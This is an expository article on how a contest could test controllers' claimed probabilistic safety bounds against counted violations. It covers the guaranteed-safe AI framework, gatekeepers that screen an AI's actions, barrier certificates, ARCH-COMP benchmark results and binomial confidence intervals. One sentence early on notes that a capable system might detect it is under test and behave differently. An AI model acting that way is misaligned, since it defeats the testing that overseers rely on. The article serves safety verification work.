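# Scoring claimed probabilistic safety bounds against observed violation rates in controller contests

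## Controllers, certified failure bounds and what a contest would test

A probabilistic safety bound is an upper limit on the chance that an automated system will break a safety rule. The systems here are controllers, which are programs that choose the actions of a machine or process step by step, such as a thermostat switching a heater or a steering policy turning a wheel. An episode is one run of a controller from a starting state to a fixed end time. It counts as a violation if the system breaks the rule at any point, even briefly, and as safe otherwise.

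In many designs for safe AI, the designers certify that the controller's violation probability, p, is no larger than a claimed bound, b, rather than that the controller never fails. They derive b mathematically, before anyone has run an episode. Because b limits how often violations should occur, other people can check it by running the controller many times in a simulator and counting the violations. A contest could check the bounds of many entrants at once.

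### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for such claims, with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the controller's actions affect its surroundings. For a thermostat, it might be an equation for the room's temperature a few minutes from now, given the heater setting and a random term for the weather. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, for example that the room stays between 17 and 23 degrees all day. The verifier is the procedure that works out how well the controller meets the specification inside the world model, and it has to produce evidence that an outsider can audit.

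In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of controller and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. If the number is the probability of a violation, the range runs from 0 to the highest probability people will tolerate. If the designers don't know how likely a disturbance is, the world model can use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and a bound must then hold for every distribution in the set.

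Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from Level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10. Levels 1 to 5 cover improvised tests, standard test suites, randomised tests, and then automated searches for inputs that make the system fail, with or without access to its internals. At Levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At Level 8, the verifier can also report how much it has covered after a finite time. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, one that the true probability, within the world model, never exceeds. Level 10 adds the requirement that the proof be short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm a proof that no human could follow.

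A contest would test Level 9 claims, but the contest itself is only Level 2 on the same scale, because running a fixed set of episodes and counting violations is a standardised test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot give high assurance, since the test inputs may differ from those the system meets later, and a capable system might detect that it is under test and behave differently. A contest has the same limits, so its use is narrower. A Level 9 guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and only if the people who built the verifier made no mistake, and a count of violations can expose an error in the model or the verifier.

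There are several reasons to accept a bound above zero. Zero is often impossible because the world model includes a disturbance with no maximum size, such as Gaussian noise, so there is always a small chance of a shock too large for any controller. The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a controller provably meets its specification inside the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of T steps, then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is about 0.905, so even a perfect proof allows a violation probability of up to about 0.095.

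Older branches of engineering also accept some probability of failure. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, but not to zero. A regulator can set a tolerated yearly frequency for accidents of a given size and hold developers to it. However, somebody has to choose that frequency, and even rare failures add up over many runs. A controller with a correct bound of 0.01 may still produce ten violations, on average, in every thousand episodes.

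### Gatekeepers and bounds on single actions

A verifier can run once, before deployment, or continuously while the system operates. If it runs continuously, it becomes part of a gatekeeper, a component that allows an AI's action only if the action passes a safety check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a core feature of their approach that the AI never acts on the world directly. They also want a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the system to a safe state, because switching off a controller can be unsafe, as it would be in a moving car.

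The check needs a number to compare with a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed one for use when nobody knows which world model is correct. They call each candidate model a theory. A learning system weights each theory by Bayes' rule, in proportion to its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the data so far. Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action, in its present context, will lead to harm, meaning a breach of the safety specification. Bengio and colleagues pick the theory for which weight multiplied by harm probability is largest, and use that theory's harm probability as the bound. Averaging the harm probabilities would be risky, because the correct theory may be in the minority. Using the most pessimistic theory would be safe, but any far-fetched theory could then block every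 action.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and give harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. The products of weight and probability are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.02. The least plausible theory has the largest product, so its harm probability, 0.2, is the bound. The weighted average is only 0.041, so a gatekeeper that used the average with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action.

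Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the true harm probability does not exceed this bound. This version of the result assumes that the true theory is among the candidates and has a starting weight above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The proof does not establish how much data is enough. Their bounds generally hold only with some probability, and tightening a bound usually lowers that probability.

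Such a bound applies to one action in one context, whereas a contest counts whole episodes. Converting a per-action bound to an episode bound is simple, but the result is much weaker. If every action that the gatekeeper lets through has a harm probability of at most δ, an episode of T actions has a violation probability of at most Tδ. With a threshold of 0.001 per action and 200 actions, b = 0.2.

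Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), partly to secure agreement on gatekeepers. In April 2025 it had nine teams working on quantitative guarantees for sectors such as infrastructure and healthcare, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In May 2026 its present director, Nora Ammann, wrote in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on tools for AI-assisted formal verification. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, the field most controllers belong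 to.

### From a barrier certificate to a number

A certificate is a checkable mathematical object from which the claimed bound follows, given the world model. One common kind, the barrier certificate, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It is a function B that assigns a non-negative number to every state of the system, a sort of danger level. Wooding, Horbanov and Lavaei (2024), in *PRoTECT*, a paper on a software tool that searches for such functions, give three conditions for a system that moves in discrete steps:

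- B is at most γ in every permitted starting state.
- B is at least λ, a larger number, in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of B one step later is at most its present value plus c.

If all three hold, then over T steps from any permitted starting state

P(violation) ≤ (γ + cT)/λ.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler who starts with £10, cannot go into debt and plays only games that are fair or worse. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever holding £100, because a higher chance would make the average outcome exceed £10. B corresponds to the gambler's money. It starts at γ or less and gains on average at most c per step, or cT in all, so the equivalent stake is at most γ + cT. A violation means that B has reached λ at some moment, and the probability of that is at most (γ + cT)/λ.

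Finding B is the hard part. PRoTECT looks for a polynomial B by requiring, for each condition, that another polynomial be a sum of squares, which can never be negative. Optimisation software then searches for suitable coefficients.

Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give PRoTECT's results on a set of shared test problems. One of these is the integrator chain, in which three quantities feed into one another as acceleration feeds into speed and speed into position. All three start somewhere between −10 and 10, and random noise disturbs each of them at every step. A violation occurs if any of them leaves the range from −10.1 to 10.1 within five steps. The control input stays fixed, so this is about the simplest controller possible. PRoTECT took about 32 seconds and returned a polynomial of degree 4 with λ = 0.007, γ = 0.001 and c = 0.0000775. With T =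 5 the formula gives

(0.001 + 0.0000775 × 5)/0.007 = 0.0013875/0.007 ≈ 0.198.

At most about one episode in five should therefore end in a violation. Most of that figure, 0.143, is γ/λ, which does not depend on episode length. The other 0.055 is the drift term, which grows with every step. With the same constants, the formula exceeds 1 from 78 steps on, so it no longer limits the violation rate.

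Abate and colleagues report a "confidence" of 0.75 for this entry, which in this literature means a guaranteed probability of safety, 1 − b, not statistical confidence. The constants imply 0.802. PRoTECT can search either for the highest confidence it can find or for any certificate that meets a minimum set by the user. Abate and colleagues chose the second option, set the minimum as high as they could, and then found constants to match. So 0.75 is probably the level they requested, and the certificate happened to do better. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a γ of 0.0014, cut to 0.001 for printing, would bring the bound to about 0.255. In the automated-anaesthesia entry, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. If its ten-second horizon means ten steps, the printed constants give a bound of about 0.068, more than the 0.05 that the reported confidence of 0.95 allows. A contest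 organiser would do well to ask for unrounded constants and recompute b from them.

The integrator-chain entry has a worse problem. Its bound is supposed to hold from every permitted starting state, but under the equations as printed it cannot hold from (10, 5, 0). The first quantity moves from there to about 10.5 in one step, and with the stated noise it ends up beyond 10.1 about nine times in ten, so a bound of 0.198 or 0.25 is too low. No function B can meet the three conditions either, because its expected value after that step would have to be at least about 0.0058, and the third condition allows at most 0.0011. Either the report misprints a region or an equation, or the numerical solver accepted a certificate that exact arithmetic would reject. A few simulated episodes from that state would have revealed the problem.

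### What a contest would count

An entrant would submit a controller and a claimed bound b, with or without the certificate behind it. The organiser would draw starting states and disturbances from the test environment, the simulator or hardware where the episodes run, and count the violations, k, over n episodes. The observed violation rate k/n estimates the true violation probability p, which nobody knows exactly. The bound is correct if b is at least p in the test environment, which may differ from the world model behind the certificate. With b = 0.25 and n = 1,000, a correct bound means that k would average at most 250 over repeated batches, though any single batch may exceed that by chance. A count of 260 would therefore be weak evidence against the bound, while 320 would be very strong evidence.

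A bound can fail by being too low. If an entrant claims 0.01 for a controller whose true violation probability is 0.05, anyone who relies on the claim faces five times the risk they accepted.

A bound can also be vacuous, so high that it rules out almost nothing. For example, b = 1 is correct for every controller. Sound methods do produce vacuous bounds. Abate and colleagues report that, on a seven-dimensional building-heating problem, one tool ran for about two hours and could then guarantee only a success probability of less than one in ten billion from any starting state.

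Counting violations can reveal that a bound is too low, but no count can refute b = 1. If the organiser only checked for refuted bounds, an entrant could tie for first by claiming b = 1 every time. The count also helps in judging how tight a bound is. If k/n is 0.003 and the claimed bound is 0.25, the bound is very probably correct but about 80 times higher than that test required. Part of such a gap may be unavoidable, because the barrier formula covers the worst permitted starting state, while k/n is an average over the states the organiser drew.

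A contest of this kind would fit naturally in ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" in which research teams apply verification tools to shared benchmarks. In its 2025 stochastic-models category, which included the integrator chain, teams reported certified probabilities, running times and memory use. One team also ran six simulations of its building controllers, enough for an illustration but far too few to test a success probability above 0.9. The 2026 proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26*, list no stochastic-models report. The organisers of several other categories state that they do not rank tools, and tools in the falsification category search for violations without certifying how rare they are. Neither the 2025 stochastic-models report nor the 2026 abstracts describe scoring claimed bounds against observed violation rates.

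## Fixing the claim and the test environment

A claimed bound is a number attached to a statement. If the entrant and the organiser interpret the statement differently, a count of violations is poor evidence of whether the bound holds.

For a thermostat with b = 0.01, the full statement might be as follows. The room starts at any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees, and the outdoor temperature follows the published weather model. From every such start, the probability that at least one of the next 288 five-minute readings is outside 17 to 23 degrees is at most 0.01. A longer episode, a colder winter or a reading every second could each push the violation probability above 0.01, even if the entrant made no mistake.

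### The terms of a claim

Before violations can count against a bound, the entrant and the organiser have to agree on:

- the safety rule, including how often the monitor (the program that decides whether an episode was a violation) checks it
- the horizon, meaning the number of steps in an episode and the duration of each
- the permitted starting states
- the disturbances, meaning the influences that the controller does not choose, and how they arise
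- whether b holds for every permitted starting state or on average and, for an average, how likely each starting state is

Published comparisons often leave part of the claim or the test environment unspecified. In ARCH-COMP's 2025 stochastic-models category, three tools analysed "automated anaesthesia", a model of a sedated patient. Abate and colleagues report that PRoTECT checked whether the patient stayed within safe limits with no control input. IMPaCT searched for a controller that would bring the patient into a target region, and IntervalMDP.jl searched for one that would keep the patient within limits for ten steps. All three results may be right, but no single batch of episodes could test all three.

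Implementations of a seven-dimensional heating problem used different equations, and in some the controller had no influence on the building. Abate and colleagues printed the equations in full for that reason. In PRoTECT's four-dimensional version, the printed starting region lies wholly outside the printed state space, because two quantities that should stay between 29 and 36 start between 8 and 10. This is probably a misprint, but an organiser who followed it would have no valid episode to run. Organisers can avoid most such trouble by publishing a single program that draws the starting state, applies the disturbances and determines whether the run was safe, along with its equations.

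A safety rule can also be stricter than its name suggests. In a lane-changing benchmark from the same report, a "collision" occurs when the ellipses drawn around two cars intersect. Each car is 1.61 metres wide and its ellipse about 2.28 metres, so two cars side by side can count as colliding with 67 centimetres of clear space between them. This is a sensible safety margin, but an entrant who certified a bound on contact between the car bodies could fail a test that used the ellipses.

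Disturbances need particular care because some uncertain quantities vary at random and others are fixed but unknown. NASA's Langley Research Center has set engineers challenges that distinguish between the two. *Model Calibration via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Bai, 2021) describes one in which some quantities follow a probability distribution and others have a fixed value somewhere in a known set. *A Bayesian Model Updating Framework for Systems Under Hybrid Uncertainties* (2026) takes up another, which also combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single input. That input varies at random, but entrants know only that its mean lies between 0.6 and 0.8. They receive 50 observations in all to narrow down eight unknown constants.

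In a controller contest, the weight of a drone's payload could vary between episodes or stay fixed for the whole test. Suppose there are ten equally likely weights, and the drone always crashes with the heaviest and never with the others. If the organiser draws a new weight for each episode, the crash probability p is 0.1. If one weight applies throughout the test, p is 1 for the heaviest weight and 0 for any other.

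Some disturbances, such as human behaviour, have no agreed probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours, so that the bound holds whatever pedestrians do within the set. A test is milder than the claim if it picks pedestrians' behaviour at random from the set, and harsher if it includes behaviour outside it.

Entrants may also want to attach conditions to their claims, such as "provided the wind stays below 10 metres per second". The organiser then has to decide in advance how to treat windier episodes. If those episodes don't count, entrants can write conditions that exclude most of the difficult ones. Imposing one set of disturbances on everybody is simpler.

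### Every starting state, or the average

Suppose a robot can start in only two places, A and B. From A it never breaks the rule, and from B it breaks the rule in half of all episodes. The entrant claims b = 0.01 for every starting place, which is too low by a factor of 50 at B. The organiser starts 99% of episodes at A and 1% at B, so

p = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

About 50 violations would occur in 10,000 episodes, and a bound of 0.01 allows 100 on average. The false claim passes easily, and a larger test of the same design would be even more likely to pass it.

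A bound that holds for every starting state also holds on average, however the organiser weights the states. Too many violations on average therefore refute a worst-case claim, but a low average does not confirm one. To test the claim about B, the organiser has to run episodes from B. If the starting states form a continuous range, the organiser can divide it into cells and test each one, or use special methods to search for bad starting states.

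A safety bound can depend heavily on the starting state. IntervalMDP.jl divided the safe region of the anaesthesia problem into 4,800 cells and computed a guaranteed minimum probability of safety for each. Abate and colleagues report 99.98% for the best cell and 34.31% on average. As violation bounds, these are 0.0002 for the best cell and 0.657 for a start drawn evenly from the whole region. An entrant who claimed 0.0002 without naming the cell might look very good or badly wrong, depending on where the organiser started the episodes. The tool's upper limits on the probability of safety averaged about 100%, so the low average guarantee may be due to the method and not the controller.

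A claim can also be an average over starting states and a worst case over disturbances. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) certify regions from which a wheeled robot can retreat to safety in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*. They draw starting states evenly from a region and simulate each retreat without disturbances. They also calculate how far the permitted disturbances could have pushed the robot off course by each moment. A run counts as a success only if the robot avoids every obstacle and reaches safety with at least that much room to spare.

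The resulting bound is an average over starting states, but it covers the worst permitted disturbance, so a test with random pushes would be too easy. A faithful test would draw the starting state at random, let an adversary choose the pushes, and record a violation if any permitted choice made the robot fail.

### Proofs, confidence statements and Bayesian probabilities

Entrants can mean different things by "the probability is at most b", and what counts as failure depends on which they mean.

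A barrier certificate is a proof relative to a model. If p exceeds b in the certified model, there is a mistake in the proof or in the software that produced it. If p exceeds b only in another environment, the bound is incorrect there, but the proof may still be valid.

When designers don't know the equations, they can derive a bound from data. Such a bound holds with confidence 1 − δ, which means that if they repeated the procedure on fresh data, the bound would be too low at most a fraction δ of the time. For instance, if Muenprasitivej and Aksaray saw no failure in 1,375 runs, they could claim a failure probability of at most 0.01 with δ equal to one in a million, because 0.99^1,375 is just under one in a million. A sound method can still produce a wrong bound if the data are unlucky. Judges can mark that bound as wrong, but to reject the method they need to find more wrong bounds than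 δ allows over many claims.

Confidence statements can have several layers. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, work from observed transitions, each consisting of a state and the state that followed it. A typical claim has three parts:

- With confidence 1 − δ over the sample,
- at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states
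- have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of leading to another safe state one step later.

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.01, one terrible state does not refute the claim, because up to 1% of states may be as bad as they like. At worst, that 1% always fails and the other 99% fail with probability 0.01, which gives an average failure probability of

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

If states are drawn evenly from the safe set, an observed one-step failure rate well above 2% would therefore refute the claim. To test it more closely, the organiser could draw many states, run many disturbances from each, and estimate the fraction of states whose one-step failure probability exceeds 0.01.

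Wu and colleagues note that the same data also support a simpler claim, that the average one-step failure probability is at most α₁ × α₂ = 0.0001. They derive the layered claim from this one, since the average would exceed 0.0001 if more than 1% of states had a failure probability above 0.01. An entrant with one dataset can therefore validly make either claim, but the limits they place on the average differ by a factor of about 200. Wu and colleagues give two methods for single transitions. For a barrier function with ten adjustable coefficients and δ = 0.001, the method that needs less data requires about 358,000 transitions for either claim.

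Neither wording gives a bound for a whole episode. The 1% is the bad states' share of the safe set's volume, not the share of time the controller spends in them, so a controller that steers towards them could fail almost every time. Wu and colleagues propose applying the guarantee again at each step, but acknowledge that it does not ensure safety along every trajectory. Multiplying a one-step bound by the number of steps is valid only if the bound holds in every state the system visits, so an entrant would need a further argument to turn such a claim into b.

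Part-X searches for inputs that break a rule and gives 95% confidence limits on the share of permitted inputs that break it. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists its results for the competition's falsification category. For one rule about a line of five cars, Part-X found a violating input in nine of ten trials, and the organisers' checking program confirmed all nine. Yet the listed upper limit on the share of violating inputs is zero. That limit contradicts the confirmed violations unless the violating inputs are isolated points with no volume. A small positive limit could be consistent with them, because a search can succeed even when violating inputs are rare. The report publishes these figures without analysing them in depth.

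A Bayesian claim is a probability that takes account of uncertainty about the world model itself. Suppose the entrant's data leave a 98% chance that a road is dry, with a violation probability of 0.001, and a 2% chance that it is icy, with a violation probability of 0.5. Then

b = 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.011.

If the test road is dry, the observed rate will be about 0.001 and the claim will look 11 times too cautious. If it is icy, the rate will be about 0.5 and the claim will look 46 times too low. Neither result shows that the entrant's probabilities were wrong, because one road is effectively one observation, however many episodes the organiser runs on it.

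The organiser could choose a new road for each episode, using published frequencies, so that the claim becomes an ordinary average. Otherwise the judges can only check whether many such claims, about many different worlds, are right on the whole. The entrant's calculation can also introduce error. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that exact Bayesian inference over world models usually takes too much computation, so designers have to approximate it.

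### Choosing the test environment

The organiser can run episodes in the certified model, in a richer simulator, in variations of the model that entrants have not seen, or on hardware. The meaning of a violation rate above b depends on which of these the organiser uses.

A correct proof establishes the claim for the certified model, so testing in that model can only find errors in the proof, the code or the sampling, such as the possible error in the integrator chain's certificate. Sampling errors can be subtle when the model runs in continuous time, because a simulator has to move in steps. If it checks a room's temperature once a minute, it will miss a violation that begins and ends between two checks, and the observed violation rate will be too low.

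A simulator might include friction, delays or faulty sensors that the certified model leaves out. The test then measures the quality of the world model as well as the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, if feasible, to err on the side of caution. If a designer's model meets this requirement, the bound will also hold in the simulator.

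Small errors in the model can matter more than the certified bound. For a model that is wrong with probability at most ε = 0.00001 at each of 1,000 steps, the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues gives a guarantee of

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.990,

which allows about 1% failure. An entrant who claims b = 0.0001 is claiming a hundred times less than that. To keep the contribution of model error down to 0.0001, ε would have to be about one in ten million. If the proof itself allows violations with probability 0.0001, the two figures add up to slightly more than 1%, and almost all of it comes from the model.

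Few designers could justify an ε that small. One exact meaning of "wrong with probability at most ε" is that the model's probability for any event at the next step differs from the true probability by at most ε. If the noise is Gaussian and its standard deviation is 5% larger than in the model, ε is about 0.024, and the formula's upper bound on the failure probability after 100 steps is about 91%.

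The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual effect may be far smaller, but even a small modeling error can make a tight bound false. Suppose a violation occurs when a single Gaussian shock exceeds four times the model's standard deviation in either direction. The probability under the model is 0.000063, so b = 0.0001 is correct. If the real standard deviation is 5% larger, the probability is 0.00014 and the bound is too low. A designer who expects such an error can certify the controller for a range of noise levels, but this requires a higher b.

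Designers can also measure the difference between model and simulator and include it in the proof. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to estimate this difference and give a formal guarantee that covers the entire state space, including states where they collected no data. They demonstrate the method on a pendulum and a wheeled robot. A designer can then certify a controller against the model plus a margin for the difference.

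*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the approach to simulators with random behaviour, but it uses the expected trajectory as an approximation. This is a serious limitation for a contest because a system can break a rule in many episodes even if its expected trajectory is safe. The paper leaves direct measurement of the gap with real-world data to future work.

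If entrants know the test simulator exactly, they can estimate p by running it themselves, without a certificate. To prevent this, the organiser can publish a range for each uncertain quantity and keep the test values secret. A bound claimed for the whole range must then hold at every value within it. If the organiser picks a value outside the range, a failure shows a limit of the controller, not an error in the certificate.

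Drone racing provides a precedent for this kind of variation. *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023) describes a contest at the 2022 IROS robotics conference where entrants designed controllers to fly a tiny quadrotor through a series of gates. The scenarios included wind, disturbances to the control inputs, and uncertainty about the drone's mass and inertia and the positions of the gates. The organisers used four levels of simulation, followed by real flights. They judged flying performance on the last episode of each level. This is reasonable for a race, but one episode per level is too few to test a probability, because a drone that crashes in one flight out of five will usually complete any given flight.

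Hardware is the hardest test because it includes effects that nobody thought to model. Ivanov and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer a small racing car using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They verified the networks in a model and then ran them on a real car. The car behaved safely about 90% of the time when all reflective surfaces were covered, and crashed more often when they were left uncovered. A violation rate of about 10% would refute a claimed bound of 0.01 on this track without showing that the proof was wrong.

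Hardware results can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million safe miles. If human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars, the old failure rate may no longer apply.

### Disputed verdicts

A monitor that wrongly flags one safe episode in a thousand adds about ten false violations to a batch of 10,000, whereas a correct bound of 0.0001 allows one real violation on average. The monitor's errors therefore need to be much rarer than real violations.

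In ARCH-COMP's falsification category, which has faced this problem, teams submit inputs that they believe will make a simulated system break a rule. Since 2021, organisers have used an independent program to check that each input is within the permitted range and causes a violation. Khandait and colleagues describe several disagreements in 2025.

One false report of a violation arose because a tool called FalCAuN divides time into coarse steps. In the five-car benchmark, it observes the system every 5 seconds, although the benchmark samples every 0.01 seconds. One rule concerns the gap between the last two cars. At every moment in the first 65 seconds, a period of at least 5 seconds in which the gap stays at 8 or more must begin within the next 30 seconds. If the only such period begins between two observations, FalCAuN can miss it and report a violation that did not happen.

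The checking program did not confirm all of the tool's results for this rule. FalCAuN can track the highest and lowest values between points, but this prevents the error only when a rule does not nest one time condition inside another. In a contest, coarse steps can create false violations of a rule that something must eventually happen, and hide real violations of a rule that something must always hold.

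The disagreement over a throttle value came from rounding. One rule for an engine's fuel controller applies only to throttle angles below 61.2 degrees, and a tool called ARIsTEO found violations at angles very slightly below that limit. The required file format limited the number of digits to limit file size, so the export rounded the angles to exactly 61.2, and the checking program rejected the inputs as forbidden. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the program and the participants were both correct and that the format was at fault.

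The program also rejected several reported violations in a benchmark with a neural-network controller, but manual inspection confirmed them. The program's developer was not taking part that year and the organisers had no time to trace the fault, so they accepted the teams' results.

An organiser can prevent much of this by publishing the monitor before the contest, with test cases that lie exactly on each limit. If the organiser also stores the starting state, disturbances and random seed of every episode at full precision, anyone can replay a disputed episode. A second, independently written monitor would catch some of the remaining errors. The rules should state in advance who decides when the monitors disagree. If a monitor is corrected, the organiser should use it to recheck every entrant's episodes, not only the disputed ones.

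### Tracing a failed bound to its cause

Once the judges trust the verdicts, they can compare the contest's safety rule with the one in the certificate. If the recorded episodes violate the contest's rule but not the entrant's, the problem is the specification. This would be true for the entrant who bounded contact between car bodies if the cars came within 67 centimetres of each other without touching.

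If the rules match, the judges can run a fresh batch of episodes in the certified model. Too many violations suggest an error in the proof or the code, because errors in the world model cannot affect a test run inside it. For a barrier certificate, the judges can check whether the expected value of the barrier function rises by more than the certificate allows at any state in the violating episodes.

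Sometimes the error is in the theorem behind a method. Wu and colleagues found that an earlier theorem was invalid because its proof used the same samples for two stages of a statistical argument. They also question a method that uses its full error allowance at each of several stages. If each of five stages may be wrong with probability 0.01, the whole result may be wrong with probability up to 0.05. If the method and the code seem correct, the entrant can repeat the derivation with new data. A bound that was too low only by chance will usually be higher the second time.

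If the bound holds in the certified model and fails only in the test environment, the world model is the likely cause. The judges can enter the state and action from each step of a violating episode into the certified model and compute the probability of what happened next. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and the judges could use logs from such a monitor to decide where to start.

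Ivanov and colleagues traced their racing car's crashes to surfaces that reflected the laser beams away, which made the sensor report open space where there was a wall. Covering those surfaces made crashes less frequent. When the researchers reproduced the same patterns of sensor faults in simulation, the unsafe behaviour appeared there too. They could not train a controller that coped with the faults. A later paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), adds a model of the sensor noise so that designers can account for it when they verify a controller.

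## How many episodes a test needs

Once the claim, the test environment and the monitor are settled, the organiser still has to decide how many episodes to run. This is a problem in statistical model checking, which uses random simulations to estimate or test the probability of an event with a stated error rate. In the simplest version, the organiser fixes the number of episodes, n, in advance. Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is clear can use fewer episodes, but they need different thresholds.

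The calculations assume that episodes are independent and that each has the same violation probability p. The number of violations, k, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k violations) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. The assumption fails if episodes share something random, such as a gust pattern that the organiser draws once for the whole batch, or if the simulator reuses a random seed.

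### The refutation test

To test a claimed bound b, the organiser calculates how often a controller with p exactly equal to b would produce at least as many violations as the test did. That is the most favourable case for the entrant, because a controller with a smaller p would produce so many violations even less often. The test rejects the bound if

P(k or more violations, given p = b) ≤ α,

where α is the false-refutation rate, the largest chance the organiser will accept of rejecting a correct bound.

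Suppose b = 0.001, n = 1,000 and α = 0.05. If p = b, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 violations are 0.368, 0.368, 0.184 and 0.061, so the probability of three or more is 0.080 and the probability of four or more is 0.019. Refuting the bound therefore takes at least four violations, even though three in 1,000 is already three times the claimed rate. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual false-refutation rate is 1.9%, well below the 5% allowed.

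Large bounds are much easier to test. In the earlier example of b = 0.25 and 1,000 episodes, a controller whose true violation rate equals its bound produces 260 or more violations in about a quarter of batches, but 320 or more in fewer than one in a million.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

The organiser can use the same calculation to find every b that the count would refute. Four violations in 1,000 episodes refute every bound below about 0.00137, so that value is a 95% lower limit on p. The upper limit is about 0.0091, the value of p at which four or fewer violations would have a probability of 5%.

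Limits found this way form the Clopper-Pearson interval. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a formula that most statistics packages can evaluate directly. For a two-sided interval with error rate δ,

- the lower limit is the δ/2 quantile of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution
- the upper limit is the 1 − δ/2 quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

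If there are no violations (k = 0), the lower limit is 0. A claimed bound is wrong only if it is too low, so a test to refute it needs only the lower limit and can use all of α for it. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower limit is smaller than the one-sided limit. For four violations in 1,000 episodes, the two-sided interval runs from 0.0011 to 0.0102.

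Budde and colleagues call a statistical method sound if its intervals contain the true probability p at least as often as stated, whatever p is. Clopper-Pearson intervals meet this standard by construction. Many popular intervals meet it only on average over all values of p between 0 and 1, so their coverage can fall short when p is close to 0, as nearly every p is in a safety contest.

### The Okamoto bound

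Another sound method rests on an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959:

P(k/n − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof resembles the gambler's argument behind barrier certificates. For any positive s, the quantity e^(s(k − np)) is never negative, and its average is at most e^(ns²/8). If k/n exceeds p by at least ε, the quantity is at least e^(snε). The probability of this is at most the average divided by e^(snε), and so at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Setting s = 4ε minimizes this bound and gives the inequality.

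To get a two-sided interval of half-width ε, the user allows an error of δ/2 on each side and solves for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For 95% confidence and a half-width of 0.01, this comes to 18,445 episodes. Budde and colleagues report that Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, and that maximum applies when the observed rate is one half. If 9,701 episodes produced no violation at all, the Clopper-Pearson interval would run from 0 to only 0.00038. (Anyone copying the Okamoto formulas should use the extended version of the paper, because two of the inequalities point the wrong way in the conference proceedings.)

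The factor of two understates the problem for small bounds because Okamoto's inequality has to hold for every p, including one half, where counts vary most. In the earlier example of b = 0.001 and 1,000 episodes, a refutation test based on it would require 40 violations instead of four. Showing that a bound is correct also takes far more episodes with this inequality. To bring the one-sided upper limit down to 0.001 after a run with no violations, the Okamoto method needs about 1.5 million episodes and the exact calculation needs 2,995. Dividing b by ten multiplies the Okamoto figure by a hundred and the exact one by ten.

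Even in tiny samples, Hoeffding's inequality can give a noticeably wider interval than the Clopper-Pearson method. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, use the example of a possibly biased die that shows no ones in five throws. The 90% interval for the chance of a one is 0 to 0.55 with Hoeffding's inequality, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the same as Okamoto's, and 0 to 0.45 with Clopper-Pearson. The algorithms they review, which learn a model of the system from samples, still usually use Hoeffding's inequality. The three researchers also prove that a recent alternative is a weaker version of Clopper-Pearson.

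### Intervals that fail near zero

The textbook interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. If there are no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the point 0. With a true violation rate of p = 0.001 and n = 1,000 episodes, this happens in 37% of batches, so the "95%" interval contains the true value only 63% of the time.

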